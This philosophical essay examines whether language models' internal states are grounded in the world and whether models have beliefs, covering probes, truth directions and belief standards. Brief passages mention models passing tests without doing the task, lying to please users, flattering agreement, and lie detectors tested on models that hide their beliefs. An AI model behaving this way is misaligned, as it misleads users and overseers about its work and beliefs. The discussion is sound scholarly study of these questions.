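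Whether an internal state is wrong can depend on which content it has. For example, before a model outputs a verb, a state that varies with the grammatical number of the subject will usually vary with the number of the coming verb too. Its content could be THE SUBJECT IS PLURAL or A PLURAL VERB COMES NEXT. A probe trained on either feature would do well, and reversing the state would change the verb in both cases. Now suppose the model outputs "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", and the probe reads SINGULAR. The state was wrong if it is about the subject, but right if it is about the coming verb, because a singular verb did come next.

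Further experiments can narrow the choice of content. If reversing the state also makes the model refer to the keys as "it" a few words later, the state affects more than the verb, and the first content explains this better. But other contents would fit as well, such as TREAT THIS PHRASE AS SINGULAR, which is an instruction and can't be false.

The theories that disagreed about the frog are likely to disagree here too. For Neander, a state's content depends on what the state has the function of responding to. Her view favours the subject, which comes before the state and can cause it, while the verb doesn't exist yet. For Millikan, content depends on what must be true for the later parts of the system to do their job. During pre-training, that job is to predict the next word of an existing text, so her view could favour the verb. Neander and Millikan could accept the results of every probe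 and intervention and still disagree about whether the model had made a mistake about the keys or only a bad prediction.

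## Whether training on text can make internal states about the world

Suppose researchers find a state in a language model that carries information about whether a passage concerns Paris, and show that the model uses it to choose its next words. The state could be about the city or about the word "Paris". References to the city and the word itself nearly always occur together in text, so a probe trained to detect either would do well.

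If the state also occurs when a passage mentions "the French capital", but not when it mentions Paris, Texas, then it isn't simply tracking the word "Paris". This would resemble the constancies Burge looks for in perception. But the state might still be about a kind of passage rather than a city. Paris affects a model only through what people have written, much as a cup affects a brain only through the light that reaches the retina. A theory of content has to explain which part of such a causal chain a state is about.

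### From symbols to vectors

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised a general form of this question about classical AI programs, which manipulate symbols by explicit rules. His *symbol grounding problem* is how a program's symbols could refer to things in the world without relying on people to interpret them. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese would face a similar problem. Each entry would lead only to more characters, and none would connect the character for "horse" with actual horses.

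Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that language models seem to face the same difficulty, although they compute with vectors rather than symbols. Training places the vectors of similar words close together, whereas a programmer chooses symbols arbitrarily, but this closeness only relates vectors to each other. The *vector grounding problem* is how vectors could refer to things in the world without an outside interpreter.

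Coelho Mollo and Millière call a meaning *intrinsic* if it doesn't depend on such an interpreter. This isn't quite the same as original intentionality, because they count human sentences as intrinsically meaningful even though they think sentences get their meaning from speakers' beliefs and intentions. A state in a model could therefore have an intrinsic meaning that it owes to the people who wrote the training text. They also expect a model's outputs to get their meaning from its internal states, whereas Grindrod thinks the outputs can be meaningful even if those states are about nothing. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that a grounded model understands anything. Cells in the visual cortex may represent edges without knowing what an edge is.

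### Five kinds of grounding

Researchers use "grounding" for several different things, which Coelho Mollo and Millière separate. The table applies their distinctions to the word "dog".

| Kind of grounding | What it connects "dog" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Dogs |
| Sensorimotor | Sensory or motor representations, such as an image of a dog |
| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
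| Communicative | What the other person in a conversation means by "dog" |
| Epistemic | Stored information about dogs, for example in a database |

Only referential grounding connects a word to something other than another representation. Harnad's own solution was to link symbols to sensorimotor representations of how objects look and of the features that distinguish one category from another. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that an image of a dog needs grounding too. If the image is about dogs because it resembles them, then the resemblance, rather than the link between word and image, provides the connection to dogs. Similarly, a database entry can't ground the word "dog" until something makes the entry about dogs. They allow an exception for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they permit.

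Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts this approach but thinks it treats reference too much like a link between one word and one thing. We judge whether someone is referring to Paris by what she can do with the name, such as distinguish the city from Paris, Texas, accept corrections and keep to the subject as the conversation moves on. Rhee calls this pattern a *referential profile* and argues that a model could acquire one only through the relations between words that human practice has left in text. On this view, a model's referential grounding would develop through relational grounding.

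That seems to explain how a model could tell one city from another. But Tolkien's invented Rivendell also has a detailed profile, so a profile alone can't distinguish a state about a real place from one about an invented place. We still need a connection with the place itself. Rhee agrees that grounding comes from people's dealings with the world.

### A causal link and a function

Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a state is referentially grounded only if it stands in a causal-informational relation to the thing it represents and has acquired the function of carrying that information through a history of selection or learning. The system must also use the information, and the tests on grammatical number and Othello were meant to show that models do.

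One view is that models meet the causal requirement through the people who wrote the training text. Most of us are likewise connected with enriched uranium only through what we have heard or read. Word order can also carry information about the world. For example, "Veni, vidi, vici" lists Caesar's arrival, his look around and his victory in the order they happened.

However, causal links are much easier to establish than the function, since every effect carries some information about its causes. The philosopher Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that training to predict words gives a model no function that involves the world. As Grindrod explains the argument, the task concerns only probabilistic relations between words. If a guidebook says that a bridge is open, the training algorithm rewards the model for predicting "open", whether or not the bridge is open. Grindrod supports the argument by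 pointing out that a model could learn to predict an artificial language whose expressions referred to nothing. He also notes that Butlin has since modified his view and presented the new version publicly.

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a language model's *proximate* function is to predict the next token. They distinguish this from its *ultimate* functions, which are the things it achieves by predicting tokens. A heart muscle, for example, circulates blood by contracting. If training favours a model's internal states because they help it describe the world correctly, then those states may have a function that involves the world, even though the model does everything by predicting tokens. In the revised version of their paper, they argue separately that post-training and pre-training can favour states for this reason.

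### Training for true answers

Their argument from post-training is the more confident of the two. Suppose developers ask people to compare pairs of answers and always prefer the more truthful one. The developers could then adjust the model by *direct preference optimisation*. Let *a* be the preferred answer and *b* the rejected one, let *p₀* be the probability the model gave an answer before this training, and let *p* be the probability it gives now. Training reduces

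−ln σ( β [ ln(p(a)/p₀(a)) − ln(p(b)/p₀(b)) ] )

where β is a positive constant and σ is again a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The quantity falls as the true answer becomes more probable, relative to its starting point, than the false one. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this selects internal states for carrying information about the world, because states that do so make true answers more likely. When the model then outputs a falsehood, one of those states may have failed to perform its function, as a damaged gland fails to secrete melatonin. The model doesn't have to be reliable for this to be so.

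On the usual theory, a trait's function depends on why it persists, so a state that pre-training produced could acquire a new function if post-training preserves it because it helps the model give true answers. Feathers acquired a further function in this way. They probably kept animals warm before any animal flew, and later persisted because they helped with flight.

One objection is that the formula includes only answers and preferences, so training may select for states that track what raters believe. In the guidebook example, if the council has closed the bridge, raters who check the guidebook will prefer the answer "open", and only those who contact the council will prefer "closed".

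The worry restricts the argument but doesn't defeat it. A trainer who teaches a guide dog to stop at kerbs rewards it when *she* thinks there is a kerb, and she sometimes makes mistakes. It is still natural to say that the dog has learned to detect kerbs rather than her opinions about them, because she is usually right and kerbs explain why. If she regularly mistook painted lines for kerbs, it would be much less clear what the dog had learned. The case for a function that involves the world is therefore strongest where post-training raters check the facts, and weakest where they reward an answer for sounding confident. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their claim to domains where training emphasised accuracy.

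They add that helpfulness and harmlessness also depend on the world, since instructions for mending a tap are helpful only if they work on taps. In *Does ChatGPT refer?* (2025), Wheeler uses Millikan's terms to appeal to designers' intentions. On this account, the standard of correctness would be truth, whatever the raters believed. But if the model's function comes only from its designers' intentions, the model seems to be like a thermometer, whose contents are derived.

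### What prediction might select for

According to the argument from pre-training, a model can predict text more efficiently by keeping track of the situations the text describes. Each situation can be described in many ways, and the model can then predict many of those descriptions without memorising each one. Suppose a corpus gives the distance between every pair of 30 towns on a plain. A model could store all 435 distances, or it could store two coordinates for each town, 60 numbers in total, and calculate the distances from those. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training favours the second kind of solution, because learning to predict text is mathematically equivalent to learning to compress it.

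Their main example is Othello-GPT, whose record of the board helps it predict legal moves. They think pre-training establishes functions of this kind only in limited domains. A game has fixed pieces and exact rules, whereas most text is about much less orderly things. They also suggest that a prompt can set a standard of correctness for the length of a conversation. In Patel and Pavlick's colour experiment, for example, the right answer depends on what the colours are like, and the model may in effect infer that this is the task.

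Butlin's 2021 argument needs more than the fact that pre-training rewards prediction to refute this. Tracking flies helped the frog's ancestors reproduce, but that didn't make the frog's states about reproduction. Similarly, tracking towns could help a model predict text without making its states about text.

But the frog's ancestors needed real flies to eat, whereas a model in pre-training needs only to match what people wrote. If every guidebook put a town in the wrong place, training would favour coordinates that put it there too. So it is at least as plausible that the coordinates have the function of matching the guidebooks' geography as that they have the function of matching the real geography. This difference disappears in Othello, because a list of moves completely determines the position of the discs and can't be wrong about it. Othello is therefore a clean experiment, but a poor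 guide to whether a model's states are about Paris itself, which may be quite different from what people have written about it.

### Two models with the same weights

These arguments depend on a model's history, so they imply that two identical models could differ in content. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a *Swamp LLM*, named after Davidson's Swampman, which has never been trained on any text but whose random starting weights happen to be identical to the final weights of a trained model. They hold that its states have no causal link to the world and no functions, and so represent nothing.

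In a variation, the second model goes through only pre-training, but by luck ends up with the same weights that the first acquired through pre-training and post-training. The second model could then have any grounding that pre-training provides, but the states that post-training grounded in the first model would have no grounding in the second.

The two models would have the same activations and outputs for every input, so no probe or intervention could tell them apart. Someone who accepts this theory has to look at the training records as well as the network. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that even brief further training would begin to give the Swamp LLM's states functions. This is consistent, but it means a very small change in a model's behaviour could accompany a large change in what its states are about.

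### Whether fine-tuning is too marginal

Grindrod finds that kind of result implausible because it would be odd for "a relatively marginal procedure" to make the difference between a system with intentional states and one without. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was impressive before any fine-tuning and improved on earlier models that had been fine-tuned. People ask whether models are in meaningful states because the models perform so well, and Grindrod attributes that performance to pre-training.

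Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that performance and grounding are separate questions. A simple animal may have states that represent its surroundings, and a complex machine may do impressive things without any such states. Their argument requires only that post-training introduce a standard of correctness that involves the world, which it could do while improving the model very little. This answers the objection as Grindrod states it, because even a brief stage of training could introduce that standard. Grindrod could still ask for more evidence that a light adjustment changes the function of particular states and not just the style of the answers.

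His premise is also less secure than it was. Grindrod expected GPT-4 to show the same pattern as GPT-3, but he acknowledged that OpenAI's technical report focused on a version already trained on human feedback. Millière and Buckner, citing papers by OpenAI in 2024 and DeepSeek in 2025, report that the most advanced models now go through a further stage of post-training, which teaches them to write out a series of steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. These models consistently outperform ordinary language models on reasoning tasks, and writing out steps lets them solve some problems they couldn't solve in a single pass through the network. Post-training now helps to explain why the leading models are impressive, so it is hard to call it marginal.

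The kind of reward matters as well as its effect on performance. In *reinforcement learning*, an algorithm makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Developers can have a program check a model's answer to a mathematical problem, or run its code to see whether it works. If the model can use tools, it may run the code itself during training, read the error message and try again. Running broken code exposes the failure even when a confident explanation might fool a rater.

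This training answers the worry about raters' beliefs more directly than training on preferences does. A file that a model must repair exists outside its network, and success depends on the file's contents. But tests can be faulty too, and a model may find a way to pass them without doing the task. The training also favours subjects with easily checked answers, so it could give a model's states functions that concern files and programs without giving any state a function that concerns Paris. Mathematical problems help even less, because their answers don't depend on what the world is like.

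Rewarding a model for the right answer also doesn't give every intermediate sentence the function of being true. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that whether the written steps are valid can be surprisingly unrelated to whether the final answer is correct, and that models sometimes do better after training on invalid or nonsensical steps. In those cases, training seems to have favoured the steps for their effect on the answer, regardless of their content.

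### Images and bodies

One might expect a camera to solve the grounding problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that images or a body are necessary, since they think text-only models can acquire the right functions in post-training. They also deny that either is sufficient, and give several examples:

- CLIP, a model from OpenAI, learns to match photographs with their captions. Its vectors connect words with pictures, which is a limited form of sensorimotor grounding. But Coelho Mollo and Millière see no clear standard of success beyond the matching itself, and doubt that CLIP has states with a function that involves the world.
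- Flamingo and LLaVA attach an image-processing network to an existing language model. When the language model's weights stay fixed, it keeps whatever referential grounding it had, and the images add none.
- SayCan uses a language model to break an instruction into steps that a robot can perform. Nobody retrains the language model when the robot succeeds or fails, so the body makes no difference to what the model's states are about.
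- RT-2, by contrast, learns to turn images and instructions into a robot's movements. This training can favour states that carry information about objects because the robot needs that information to handle them.

The SayCan example is convincing. If a robot drops a cup and nothing in the language model changes as a result, the accident can't have affected the functions of the model's states.

The verdict on CLIP is harder to reconcile with the argument from pre-training. Othello-GPT is trained to predict moves in lists, but Coelho Mollo and Millière think it does this by tracking a board. CLIP is trained to match photographs with captions, and an efficient way to do this would be to track whether there is a dog in the scene. A photograph normally has the caption "a dog on a beach" because a dog was on a beach. CLIP may fail to learn this in particular cases, and it would also learn to match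 a photograph with a habitually wrong caption, but the same is true of a model trained on the text of guidebooks. If efficient prediction can give Othello-GPT's states a function that concerns the board, the case for CLIP having states that concern dogs is at least as strong.

### Whether a model could think only about words

In *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*, Stoljar and Zhang (2024) argue that thinkers are by nature rational, meaning that they respond correctly to their evidence. They argue that ChatGPT would not be rational if it thought, and conclude that it doesn't think.

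According to *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026), Stoljar and Zhang deny that ChatGPT would be rational because they think its starting beliefs would always be about statistical patterns of tokens. Suppose a model believed that "Paris" often follows "The capital of France is". It could not correctly infer from this alone that Paris is the capital of France, because the evidence is about a word and the conclusion is about a city. It could correctly infer that "Paris" will probably come next, but that conclusion is only about words.

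Gottlieb and colleagues reject the claim that thinkers must be rational. A teacher who finds a bad inference in a pupil's maths homework doesn't conclude that the pupil made no inference. Likewise, a model that constantly drew bad inferences would still be thinking. They suspect that if models think at all, they do so purely by association, which is neither rational nor irrational.

This reply doesn't address the claim about tokens, which is the one that matters for grounding. The fact that models receive tokens isn't enough to support that claim. A passenger who reads a timetable receives only ink marks, but she forms a belief about a train. She can do this because she already knows what the words stand for. A sceptic will say that a model doesn't, but whether it does is the question that theories of content are meant to answer. If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, some of a model's states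 are about the world even though it receives only tokens. Stoljar and Zhang need an argument against that theory before they can assume otherwise.

### Other theories of content

A structural theory might seem to avoid the dispute about functions. Suppose the vectors for the 30 towns have the same arrangement as the towns, and the model uses that arrangement to answer questions about which towns are nearest each other. If researchers move one town's vector, the model's answers change to match. On Shea's view, the arrangement represents the towns if the model's success depends on this correspondence.

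But the arrangement of the vectors corresponds to a pattern in the guidebooks as well as to the towns, and what counts as success depends on the model's task. A model with a false map can still succeed at predicting guidebooks, but it needs a true one to direct a delivery van. To apply Shea's theory, we therefore also need to know the history of the model's training or the purpose of its designers. On Cummins's theory, the vectors have content whatever their history, but that content includes the towns, the guidebooks' pattern and everything else with the same structure. Millière and Buckner consider the claim that ordinary language models exploit correspondences with real places more controversial than the claim that Othello-GPT exploits its correspondence with the board.

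Supporters of phenomenal intentionality would say that none of these functions or structures gives a model original content unless the model is conscious. For Egan, describing the vectors as "a map of the towns" could be a useful gloss.

Cameron Buckner has defended a *forward-looking* theory, which holds that a state's content depends less on why the state developed than on how the system detects and corrects its own errors. A frog that keeps snapping at pellets gives no sign that it treats them as mistakes, whereas an animal that learns to leave them alone does. On this theory, a Swamp LLM might have states with content despite having no past, if it could recognise when its predictions had failed and adjust what it was tracking.

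For a deployed model whose weights no longer change, the adjustments would have to happen within a conversation or a task. Suppose the model tells a driver that a bridge is open, and the driver sends back a photograph of a barrier across the road. If the model withdraws its answer and plans a route round the bridge, it is correcting itself according to the state of the bridge, even though every guidebook in its training text lists the bridge as open. An apology alone would not be a correction if the model then sent the next lorry the same way.

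## From representation to belief

If a model plans a route round a closed bridge, it is natural to say that it believes the bridge is closed and wants the lorry to arrive. Beliefs, desires and intentions are *propositional attitudes*, states that take a proposition as their content. Anything that is about something is intentional, although many readers take "intentional states" to mean only propositional attitudes. A map that marks the bridge as closed is therefore intentional, even though it has no beliefs.

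Two people can have different attitudes to the same content. One driver believes that the bridge is closed and turns round. Another only supposes that it is closed, to work out what she would do, and keeps driving. So even if researchers find a state in a model with the content that the bridge is closed, they still have to find out whether the state works like a belief.

### Where the inference fails

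Suppose a novelist asks a chatbot to continue a story in which London Bridge has collapsed. Researchers find a state in the model that represents the collapse and show that the model uses it to keep the story consistent. Someone then argues:

1. The model represents that London Bridge has collapsed.
2. Representational states are intentional states.
3. Therefore, the model believes that London Bridge has collapsed.

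The second premise is true if "intentional" means "about something", but then the premises imply only that the model has a state about the collapse of London Bridge. If "intentional states" means propositional attitudes, the second premise is false, because a map has no attitudes. Even a true premise about attitudes wouldn't be enough to establish belief, since imagining is also an attitude, and the novelist imagines the collapse while knowing that the bridge is still standing.

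The argument also moves from a part of the model to the whole. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. A viewer who has measured the lines believes they are equal, but her visual system still represents them as unequal. Similarly, a state in one layer of a model could represent something the model as a whole doesn't believe, if it believes anything. To repair the argument, one would have to show what the state does in the whole system.

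### Goldstein and Levinstein's two-part case

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein treat representation and action separately. They first take five conditions from philosophical theories of representation and argue that language models meet each of them:

- *Information.* The system's states must carry information about the world. Probes could read the Othello board from Othello-GPT's activations with an error rate of only 1.7%.
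- *Causal power.* The states must affect what the system does. Besides the interventions on Othello-GPT, they cite work from 2025 that traced intermediate steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model wrote poetry, it activated features for rhyming words before it wrote the line that led up to them.
- *Familiar patterns of reasoning.* The states must influence behaviour roughly as everyday psychology would lead us to expect. GPT-4 judged whether an object was a mop much as people do. It gave more weight to the object's structure and how someone used it than to why someone had made it.
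- *Structure.* Relations among the states must match relations among the things they represent. After GPT-3 saw grids labelled only with northerly and easterly directions, it could label southerly and westerly ones.
- *Selection.* The states must result from a process like evolution. Training keeps the weights that reduce error. It doesn't change them at random, as mutation changes genes, but Goldstein and Levinstein think both processes establish a standard of success.

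Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that there is strong evidence that language models represent the world. However, the evidence comes from several systems, one of which only plays Othello, so it doesn't show that any single state in any one model meets all five conditions. They also report failures, such as some models being able to use a fact in the form "A is B" but not "B is A". They accept that a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of the conditions to some degree, but argue that language models meet them more fully.

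Goldstein and Levinstein are less certain about action. A belief normally produces action only together with a desire. A woman who believes that it is raining has a reason to take an umbrella if she wants to stay dry, but not if she wants to get wet. A system that only produces text may seem to do too little to have beliefs or desires. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that some models control robots, and that a person who could act only by writing would still have beliefs and desires.

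Goldstein and Levinstein draw part of their evidence from economic games. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Mei and colleagues (2024) found that the GPT-3 version of ChatGPT tended to propose a more generous split if it had already played the responder. GPT-4's proposals didn't change, but it tended to ask for less as a responder if it had already been the proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein take such behaviour to suggest that models can use game theory to deal with other agents. However, it could just mean that earlier text in a conversation changes a model's later output.

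Software agents provide better evidence. A coding agent can divide a task into smaller ones, write code across several files, run tests and try something else when a test fails. This behavior is easy to describe in terms of beliefs about the code, a desire to meet the user's specification and an intention to follow a plan. Goldstein and Levinstein raise three doubts: the agent gets its goal from the user, it starts each session without memories, and its training may have given it a patchwork of tendencies rather than a coherent set of goals.

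The first doubt is weak, because an employee who adopts her employer's goal still has that goal. The second doesn't apply to every product, because developers can give a system a store of information outside the model, as *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin 2026) explains. In any case, a person with severe amnesia can have beliefs during a conversation that she later forgets. The third doubt is harder to answer, because slightly rewording a question can change what a model says or does.

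Goldstein and Levinstein consider this instability potentially the most serious threat to the claim that models have beliefs and desires. One reply is that each conversation produces a separate agent. The agent that plays chess wants to win, and the agent that writes poetry the next day has no interest in chess. This doesn't explain answers that change within a single game. Another reply is that a model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and lies to achieve it, telling different people different things.

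Whether models have desires could matter morally. Goldstein and Levinstein mention the view that harm to a being depends on whether its desires are satisfied, though they add that moral status may also require consciousness. If harm does depend on desires, finding a representation of the world inside a model is not enough to show that the model can be harmed.

The suggestion that models lie is also hard to test. A liar says one thing and believes another, whereas a system without beliefs just produces inconsistent text. To tell these apart, we would need a way to measure a model's beliefs that doesn't rely on its answers.

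### Four standards for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose looking for such a measure inside the model. They want to find out whether a model internally tags sentences as true or false and uses the tags to decide what to output. An internal state is belief-like, they argue, to the degree that it meets four standards:

- *Accuracy.* The tags should be mostly correct on questions where we expect the model to have true beliefs, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain its success. This standard doesn't cover disputed questions such as whether humans have free will, since nobody can label the answers with confidence.
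- *Coherence.* If the model tags "Paris is in France" as true, it should tag "Paris is not in France" as false. Rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should make no difference. The tags should also work for combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
- *Uniformity.* The same method of reading the tags should work for cities, numbers and job applicants. Otherwise researchers couldn't use it to discover what a model believes about a new subject.
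- *Use.* The model should rely on the tags as a believer relies on beliefs. Suppose researchers change the tag on "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false. If the model then recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella for a walk in the rain, that is evidence that it was using the tag.

The standard of use closely matches one of Harding's conditions, but it is harder to test for belief than for grammar. Changing a noun from plural to singular should make "is" more likely. The effect of changing a belief should depend on the model's aims, because an honest adviser and a con man both do better with true beliefs but will say different things.

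Uniformity is a different sort of standard, which Herrmann and Levinstein call pragmatic because it ensures that the state is useful to researchers. A model that kept track of truth in a different way for every subject would fail it. They accept that such a model would have beliefs in some sense, so failing the standard isn't evidence that a model has no beliefs.

### Probes for truth

The four standards grew out of an experiment by the same two philosophers, reported in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023). Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had developed a method for training probes to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations. Levinstein and Herrmann applied it to LLaMA 30b, Meta's 60-layer model. Probes trained on statements about subjects such as animals, cities and companies were right about 82% of the time when tested on scientific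 facts.

The original statements contained few negations, so Levinstein and Herrmann turned sentences such as "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" and tested the probes again. They also trained new probes on all the original subjects, including the scientific facts, and on 550 negated statements about companies. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Layer | Facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, new probes |
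|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 |
| 56 | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 |
| 52 | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 |

About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score about 50%. A probe that ignored "not" would be wrong about a negated sentence whenever it was right about the original, and would score roughly 18%. The first probes scored between these two figures. They had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in sentences without "not", and the extra training helped only a little.

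Levinstein and Herrmann also tested a method from Collin Burns and colleagues that doesn't need anyone to label statements as true or false. The probe reads a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻ and gives each a number p between 0 and 1. Training reduces the average of

[1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻)]² + [min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))]²

The first term is small if the two numbers add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second is small if one of them is close to 0, which keeps the probe from outputting 0.5 every time. But a probe that gives 1 to every sentence without "not" and 0 to every sentence with it also reduces both terms to zero, although its outputs don't depend on whether the sentences are true. At the last layer, the probes gave sentences without "not" an average of 0.97 and sentences with it an average of 0.04. Their accuracy ranged from 50% to 57%, and 50% was the lowest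 score possible.

More examples with "not" could solve this problem, but Levinstein and Herrmann think a general one would remain. A probe might detect whether a sentence is *true and commonly believed*, rather than just true. The two properties coincide on any statements that researchers can label with confidence. Coherence doesn't distinguish them either, because the probability that a sentence is true and commonly believed and the probability that it isn't also add up to 1.

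Later probes have done better on negation. *Truth is Universal*, which addresses the failure on negated sentences, reports a classifier that separates simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that the earlier failure was due to the models, not the probes. They trained probes on affirmative sentences about six topics and tested them on their negations. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama-2-7B, succeeded on four for Llama-3.1-8B, and on all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

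However, Bao and colleagues set a low standard for success. They used a measure called AUROC, which is the chance that a probe gives a random true statement a higher score than a random false one, and counted anything above 0.5, the score for guessing, as success. Their comparison with random weights is more impressive. On statements about animals, their probes scored 1.0 with the trained Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.50 to 0.58 with its weights replaced by random ones. Training had therefore made true and false statements much easier for the probes to tell apart.

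The result also depends on which layer is probed. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France". On negated sentences, the probes at layers 4 to 10 almost always labelled true sentences false and false sentences true, but those at the middle layers classified them well. The early-layer errors can't explain the failure with LLaMA 30b, because Levinstein and Herrmann used layers near the end. The explanation based on model capability fits that case better.

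Poulis and colleagues also found that probes worked in early layers for simple facts, but only in later layers for arithmetic and for statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. They conclude that a single direction in the activations reliably marks truth mainly when the model only has to recall facts. Herrmann and Levinstein could allow for tags in different layers if researchers had a theory of where to look for each kind of statement, but without one, the evidence for uniformity is weak.

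The hardest test is a model that says the opposite of what it believes. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, evaluated lie detectors on 13 models that had acquired hidden beliefs in training, which Cooney verified in the models' written reasoning. Detectors that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that lied because of a prompt. A detector that read the written reasoning still scored 0.82, where guessing would score 0.5, but partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that showed up in that reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what models believe. So we can't yet use probes to determine whether an inconsistent chatbot is lying or has no relevant beliefs.

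### Generalized attitudes

One way to close the gap between representation and belief is to require less of a system than human belief. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers proposes that researchers interpret AI systems in terms of *generalized propositional attitudes*. Like beliefs and desires, these have propositions as their contents and help explain what a system does, but they need not share every feature of the human states, such as a connection with consciousness. He sets researchers the goal of "thought logging", which means keeping a running record of a system's attitudes.

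This proposal lets researchers investigate what a model takes to be true without first settling what human belief requires. In the novelist example, they could test whether the model's state about London Bridge affects only the story or also its answer to a tourist's question about traffic. The result would be evidence about whether the state works more like a belief or more like something imagined.

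The main danger is that people will forget the word "generalized" and may conclude that a model with a generalized belief is sincere when it claims to have that belief, or that it has interests of its own. The definition guarantees neither. It is also unclear how much of the role of belief a state must play. A thermostat has a state that varies with the temperature and controls the heating. If that is enough for a generalized belief that the room is cold, the term doesn't distinguish a language model from a thermostat. If more is necessary, we need standards for it, such as Herrmann and Levinstein's.

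### Belief as the best explanation of behaviour

*Interpretationists* hold that a system has beliefs and desires if its behaviour is complex enough and attributing these attitudes to it explains that behaviour best. They don't require any particular kind of internal state. Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, who denied that even our own intentionality is original, held views of this kind. On such views, a system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for those actions to achieve them. If a coding agent repeatedly edits one file until a test passes, the best explanation may be that it wants the test to pass and believes the fault is in that file.

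The standard objection to the view that intelligent behaviour is enough for belief comes from Ned Block, who imagined a machine with a database of every possible conversation. As Millière and Buckner describe it, the machine searches for what the user has typed and returns the matching reply. It could converse as intelligently as a person, but only by looking things up. Most people find it hard to accept that the machine believes what it says. If they are right, belief also depends on how a system produces its behaviour.

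Language models are not machines of this kind, since they can succeed on inputs they can't have stored, as Yetman's examples showed. An interpretationist can add that Block's machine couldn't exist, and that in practice nothing behaves so intelligently by looking up answers. That is a fair reason to treat behaviour as evidence of belief, but an interpretationist who gives it concedes that behaviour matters because of what it indicates about how a system works internally.

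Behaviour can also fit more than one explanation. Suppose a user insists that a bridge is open and a chatbot agrees. The chatbot may believe that the bridge is open and want to inform him, or it may believe that he wants to hear this and want to please him. Its answers to other users could help decide between the two. But if those answers change whenever the wording does, it may be at least as good an explanation that the chatbot has no settled belief about the bridge.

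### From answering a question to having a mind

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think it is a mistake to start either from theories of belief or from the details of how models compute. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), they start from everyday observations, such as that ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions. They then connect these with other capacities by principles they consider plausible. In outline, one chain runs like this:

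1. ChatGPT answered the question of what the capital of France is.
2. Answering a question implies knowing something.
3. Knowing something implies believing it.
4. Therefore, ChatGPT has beliefs.

Other links connect making a suggestion with acting, and acting with having an intention. They argue that mental capacities come as a network, so a system that has one will have the rest. They conclude that models such as ChatGPT have understanding, knowledge, beliefs, desires and intentions, but make no claim about consciousness. They don't think a model's mistakes disprove this, since people also make things up and reason badly.

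The argument depends on what "answered" means. A bank's automated telephone line answers questions about how much money is in an account, but few people would infer that it knows the balance. ChatGPT certainly answers questions in this undemanding sense, but the second step doesn't follow. If answering requires a speaker who knows something and means to share it, the second step is much more plausible, but sceptics will deny the first. "Answered" then causes the same problem as "intentional" did in the argument about London Bridge. Even people can answer a question without knowing the answer, as a pupil does by guessing "Paris".

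Cappelen and Dever insist that we are speaking literally when we say that ChatGPT answers questions, and that sceptics must give a reason to think otherwise. They can add that a telephone line handles a few fixed requests, whereas a chatbot can explain its answer, defend it and apply it to a new case. These differences do make belief a better explanation for the chatbot than for the telephone line. But the support for that conclusion then comes from the explaining and defending, which Lin would count as competence at a task, and such competence doesn't by itself show that a system is an agent. To settle the matter, we would have to see whether the model keeps its answer when someone rewords the question, and whether it acts on that answer in other tasks.
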